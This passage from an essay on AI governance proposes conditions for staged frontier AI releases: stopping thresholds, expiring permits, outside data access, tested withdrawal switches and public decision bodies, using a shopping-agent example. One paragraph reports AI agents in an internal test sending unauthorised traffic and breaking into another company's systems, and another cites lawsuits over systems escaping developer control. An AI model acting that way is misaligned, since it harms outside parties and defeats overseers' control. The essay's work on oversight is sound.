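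The argument that the stakes are still low was true of GPT-2 but weakens with every model. By 2026, Google was giving a new model to defenders first, and Moonshot was removing abilities from another before publishing it. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current models but thinks it works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. He would also allow faster releases when the developer keeps control of the model than when it publishes the weights, which seems right because a developer can withdraw a model it controls but can't recall published weights.

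He also argues that releases set precedents. If every company gets used to publishing models as soon as they are ready, each finds it harder to hold one back, and ChatGPT set off a surge of spending that had little to do with its value as a test. Some critics say that each release determines the terms of the next. The record only partly supports this. ChatGPT opened to everyone on its first day in 2022, whereas Google kept Carbon from the public for 13 days, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. Companies have kept changing their release conditions, sometimes making them stricter.

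American cities argued about scooter permits on the assumption that there would be scooters, and the next AI release seems similarly settled. It may be less certain than it looks, because a model that a company tested internally and then abandoned would leave no public trace. The known cases are therefore those in which the company chose to release the model.

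## How could frontier AI releases stay open to public decision?

Developers of frontier AI choose when each stage of a release begins, judge the results themselves and hold no permit that could run out. The city trials that left people a real choice had an end date, a known way of deciding, independent measurement and a say for non-users. An AI release would need a little more than that, because a product can gain a thousand times as many users in a day and because nobody can recall a published model. Six conditions would cover most of it:

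1. The developer writes down what the stage should find out and which result would stop the release.
2. Each stage has a limit on its scale.
3. Permission ends on a set date unless somebody renews it.
4. Outsiders can see data on use and incidents.
5. The developer has tested whether it can withdraw the product.
6. A public body decides whether the next stage goes ahead.

Suppose a company has an agent that can spend up to $200 a month of each user's money. The company tests the agent with 10,000 people for three months, then wants to offer it to all 10 million subscribers. Each user has it make ten purchases a month. These figures are made up, but OpenAI's Dots can already shop for American subscribers.

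### A result that would stop the release

The company might measure how often fraudulent sellers trick the agent, and promise not to expand if it happens even once during the test. That promise is easy to make but harder to keep if one bad purchase means holding back a finished product. The company could get around it by defining "tricked" narrowly, for example by excluding every purchase that the user approved with a tap. Someone outside the company should therefore agree to the definition before the test begins.

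Twelve developers have already published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks and could contain such a promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and did not specify who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

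The criteria were demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover only what companies wrote, not what they did. But a company that copied its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have promised much more without devising anything new.

California could enforce a written threshold, but only to a limited extent. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause does not violate it by continuing. The fine is also small compared with revenue. If the 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, the company takes in $1 million in less than four hours.

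A threshold also covers only the dangers somebody thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the tools people connect to it. The company should therefore also promise to pause for a review if something serious happens that its thresholds don't cover.

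### How big should the next step be?

Even if the test finds no fraud in 300,000 purchases, the risk may not be zero. Under the statistical "rule of three", if something has not happened in n tries, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. Here that is one fraud in 100,000 purchases. Ten million subscribers would make 100 million purchases a month, so there could still be as many as 1,000 frauds a month after the launch.

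If the company expanded to 100,000 users instead, the figure would be ten a month. After three more clean months it could move to 1 million users, and the figure would again be ten, because the test has grown along with the number of users. In general,

highest likely number of frauds a month = 3 × growth in users ÷ length of the test in months.

A thousandfold step is therefore a hundred times riskier than a tenfold step, however many testers the company starts with.

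The formula assumes that criminals would treat 10 million agents the same way as 10,000, which is unlikely because the larger group is a much more attractive target. It also assumes that frauds happen one at a time, but a single trick that worked on every agent could take $200 from every user.

| Step | Frauds a month that a clean test can't rule out | Loss if one trick works on everybody |
|---|---|---|
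| 10,000 to 100,000 users | 10 | $20 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10 | $200 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 10 | $2 billion |
| 10,000 straight to 10 million | 1,000 | $2 billion |

A limit on spending can partly substitute for a limit on users. Ten million people with a $20 limit could lose $200 million in total, the same as 1 million people with a $200 limit. Banks and card companies could enforce either limit because the payments go through them, and a financial regulator could require them to. A company could get around a limit on users by counting each business customer as one user, even if the business gives the agent to 50,000 employees.

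### Permission that runs out

The agent's ability to make payments could expire after six months unless somebody renews it. Subscribers would be less upset if they lost only that feature, so the company should build it as a separate part that it can switch off while the agent keeps planning trips and comparing prices. San Diego could not do this with its first streetlight cameras, because turning off the cameras meant turning off the lights.

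The closest existing rule is Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which lets companies test certain "high-risk" AI systems on real people before putting them on the market. The company must write a plan setting out the test's aims, methods, place, population and duration, and submit it to a national authority for approval. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it once, by up to six more.

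These rules are good but have two weaknesses. The company needs only to notify the authority to extend a test, so the real limit is a year. And if the authority does not reply to the original application within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow silent approval. An understaffed authority could therefore let tests through without reading the plans. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities the law requires, according to the news site Forkast.

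In July 2026 the EU used a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus to postpone the AI Act's main duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The package also extended the deadline for countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company tests AI for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The original deadline was August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). *Chapter VI* of the amended Act gives countries until 2 August 2027.

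The wider permission to test AI applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The new *Article 60a* of the EU AI Act lets countries allow tests of AI in further products, such as cars and aircraft. Companies therefore got more room for trials well before they must follow the rules that the trials should help them meet.

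Article 60 would probably not cover the shopping agent, because the list of high-risk systems is about uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The article also does not apply to the release of a general-purpose model. For such a release, a legislature would have to write the end date into law. Ministers have moved the end date of the English scooter trials five times, and the law would need to prevent that. It could allow one renewal, and only after the company has published the results.

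### Who sees what the agent buys?

Outsiders would need to know how many purchases the agent made, how many users complained, how many got their money back and how often somebody had to stop the agent. Monthly totals would be enough for most questions. Individual records would be more informative, but a list of purchases can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, much as the Los Angeles scooter data could reveal a visit to a therapist. An independent researcher could check a sample of the records and publish only the findings.

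Banks could provide a second set of figures, since customers dispute payments with their bank. Regulators could then compare the company's count of frauds with the banks' count. This would work only if payments made by an agent were labeled, because otherwise the company would still be the only one that knew which frauds involved an agent.

Europe has the strongest powers to demand this kind of information from developers of general-purpose models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the EU's AI Office can now inspect premises, fine companies and accept binding commitments. A developer could offer its stopping threshold as a binding commitment, which would be much harder to abandon than a threshold stated in a safety framework. In the United States, SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois emphasise public reporting of safety incidents. Companies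 can comply with reporting laws while revealing little, as Uber and Lyft did when they redacted most of their public reports.

Some developers have promised more than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026). But even people with full access can be slow to understand what they see. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in an internal test. They understood its significance only after an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into parts of another company's systems. A three-month test might be just long enough for such a discovery, but Google's 13-day stages would have ended long before it.

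### A switch that somebody has pressed

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who can stop a system. They would accept an answer only if it includes a name, a date, a number, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an honest statement that nobody has tested it. A company that says only that it could withdraw its agent at any time has provided none of these.

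In the example, the company could switch off payments for 1,000 randomly chosen testers for a week, having told everybody at the start that this might happen. It would learn how long the switch takes, what happens to half-finished orders, and how many people cannot manage without the agent. That kind of dependence kept the imaginary council from dropping a service it would have refused at the outset. If the company repeated the test at every stage, it could see dependence growing and tell the regulator before it became too great. That is worth annoying a few hundred testers. A test on a dozen employees would technically satisfy the condition but reveal little, because employees know what is going on and have other ways to shop.

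The power to stop a release is also only useful if someone is willing to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't meet this condition at all, so everybody else would have to make their decision before publication.

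### Who can say no?

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find a laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything. They propose an independent team inside each laboratory, modelled on the supervisors who work inside banks. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor. The team could halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Contracts would set up the team at first, and a law would follow. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but its first step, publishing who holds each power, requires no one's product.

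A supervisor can judge whether the agent met its threshold, but not whether people want software to do their shopping. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the developer should have strong authority over dangerous abilities, while final authority over a particular action should go to whoever authorises it and bears the consequences. Wang is writing about firms that use agents at work. A shopping agent's purchases also affect people who didn't authorise them. Shops have to handle the returns, and people without agents may find that agents have bought all the concert tickets. Neither group has a contract with the developer, so a public body would have to represent them.

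A consumer regulator could publish the test results, hear from shops, banks and people who don't use the agent, and vote within 60 days. Unless it voted yes, the agent would stay limited to its 10,000 testers. This would delay the company by two months, and the government would have to hire people who understand agents. The company could turn the hearing into a formality by announcing the launch date first, so that people discussed only the terms, as Britain did with scooters. Inviting comments is useful but not enough. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment, but commenters could not reject any of it.

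### Attempts to decide first

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would let the public, through Congress, refuse advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban "superintelligence" and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The pause reverses the usual default, because development would stay paused if the agency did nothing.

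Sanders's proposed ban covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill would have outlawed a system people were already using, which is a clear example of the problem Collingridge described.

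The sponsors say they are holding the companies to their own words. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause or delay if its safeguards fell behind. Unlike those promises, the ban on superintelligence is unconditional. A permanent ban would also settle the question, but a later Congress could repeal it, whereas no one can recall published weights. The bill has not become law. A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was introduced the same day and would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for deploying agents safely, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that companies could ignore them.

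Others have asked courts to restrict the development of new models. In June Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the court to stop the company building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups are suing under a California law against unfair competition and say they have had to divert money from other work to deal with the harms. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and deploying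 systems that can escape their developers' control.

A large user base may help a company least in court, as Napster and Aereo found. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records. But the judge has to decide whether the companies broke existing law, not whether the public wants the next model, and unfair competition law was not written to settle that second question.

Neither court had ruled by mid-November, but the Florida case may already have had an effect. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the September request, and that the company says it will not resume until it has additional safeguards. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the pause, but OpenAI will decide when the safeguards are good enough.

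### What would the delay cost?

The most common objection to conditions like these is that people lose the benefits while they wait. In the example, expanding in three tenfold steps instead of one large one would delay the full launch by six months. If the agent saves each user an hour a month and an hour is worth $10, subscribers would lose about $567 million. But an attack that worked on every agent during those months would cost them about $110 million on average instead of $2 billion. The delay is worth it only if the chance of such an attack in the six months is at least 30 per cent, which is a lot to assume.

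The best reply is that the company could give the agent to all 10 million users, instead of only 100,000, with a $20 limit that it raised as evidence came in. People would get part of the benefit at a tenth of the risk. This works well for limiting financial losses but less well for keeping the decision open, because even with the $20 limit, 10 million people would still protest if a regulator tried to take the agent away. Testing the agent can't determine how much benefit a society should give up to keep its freedom to refuse the technology.

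### Rivals and open weights

A company that accepts conditions may lose customers to one that doesn't. For the shopping agent, banks could address this by refusing payments from agents without permission. Every agent has to pay through a bank, so the rule would also apply to foreign companies and anyone who builds an agent on a downloaded model. The same approach could work wherever an AI system depends on something a government already regulates.

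It fails when a model can do harm without passing through anything of the kind, such as by finding flaws in software on somebody's own computer. An agreement between the leading companies would help, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. But the companies may be afraid to agree. Bot Mutiny, citing a CBS News report, describes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. The same companies are therefore being sued both for continuing and for allegedly planning to slow down. Congress could resolve this conflict by making such agreements legal or by imposing the conditions itself, but it cannot bind a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. The Sanders bill proposes international agreements and export controls, but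 this gap will remain until other governments join in.

### Can a hearing keep up with monthly releases?

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after opening the previous model to the public, which is half the time a European authority has to answer an application. If a developer releases a model every month and a team needs three months to check each one, the team will check four of the year's twelve models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They want developers to publish how long each model took to build, how long outsiders took to check it, and a rule, set in advance, for which checks must be finished before the next step.

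A public body could keep up with new releases if it decided what AI agents may do instead of reviewing each model. It would decide once whether agents may spend money, how much, and for how many people. A better model in the same role would only have to pass the same fraud test. The body would hold a new hearing only when a company wanted the agent to do something else, such as borrow money in the user's name.

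This deals with routine upgrades, but somebody still has to notice when an upgrade adds an ability that nobody asked about. The developer will usually know first, and it has a reason to call the change routine.

### Who can afford the rules?

Oversight costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a review costs $5 million, a company with 10 million users pays 50 cents per user and a company with 100,000 users pays $50. Conditions that apply only above a certain number of users would solve much of this problem, since a start-up with 5,000 customers would not need a hearing. The EU has taken a step to help smaller firms by giving them priority in a sandbox that the AI Office will run.

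Large companies may also influence the rules. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports federal testing of the most capable models and wants a national framework, once Congress passes one, to override state laws on the same risks. Small companies might also welcome a single set of rules. But Uber and Lyft used preemption to take control of ride-hailing away from American cities, and it could weaken lawsuits like the one in San Francisco, which rests on state law. Congress could set national minimum standards and let states add to them, though developers would then face the differing state rules that OpenAI wants to avoid.

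Agents that people already use pose a harder problem. San Diego's surveillance law let departments keep their old tools but made them get approval before using new ones. If the six conditions applied only to new agents, companies with millions of users would keep those users, while every newcomer would have to start with 10,000. Applying the conditions to everyone would be fairer, but a regulator would then have to be prepared to switch off agents that millions of people rely on.
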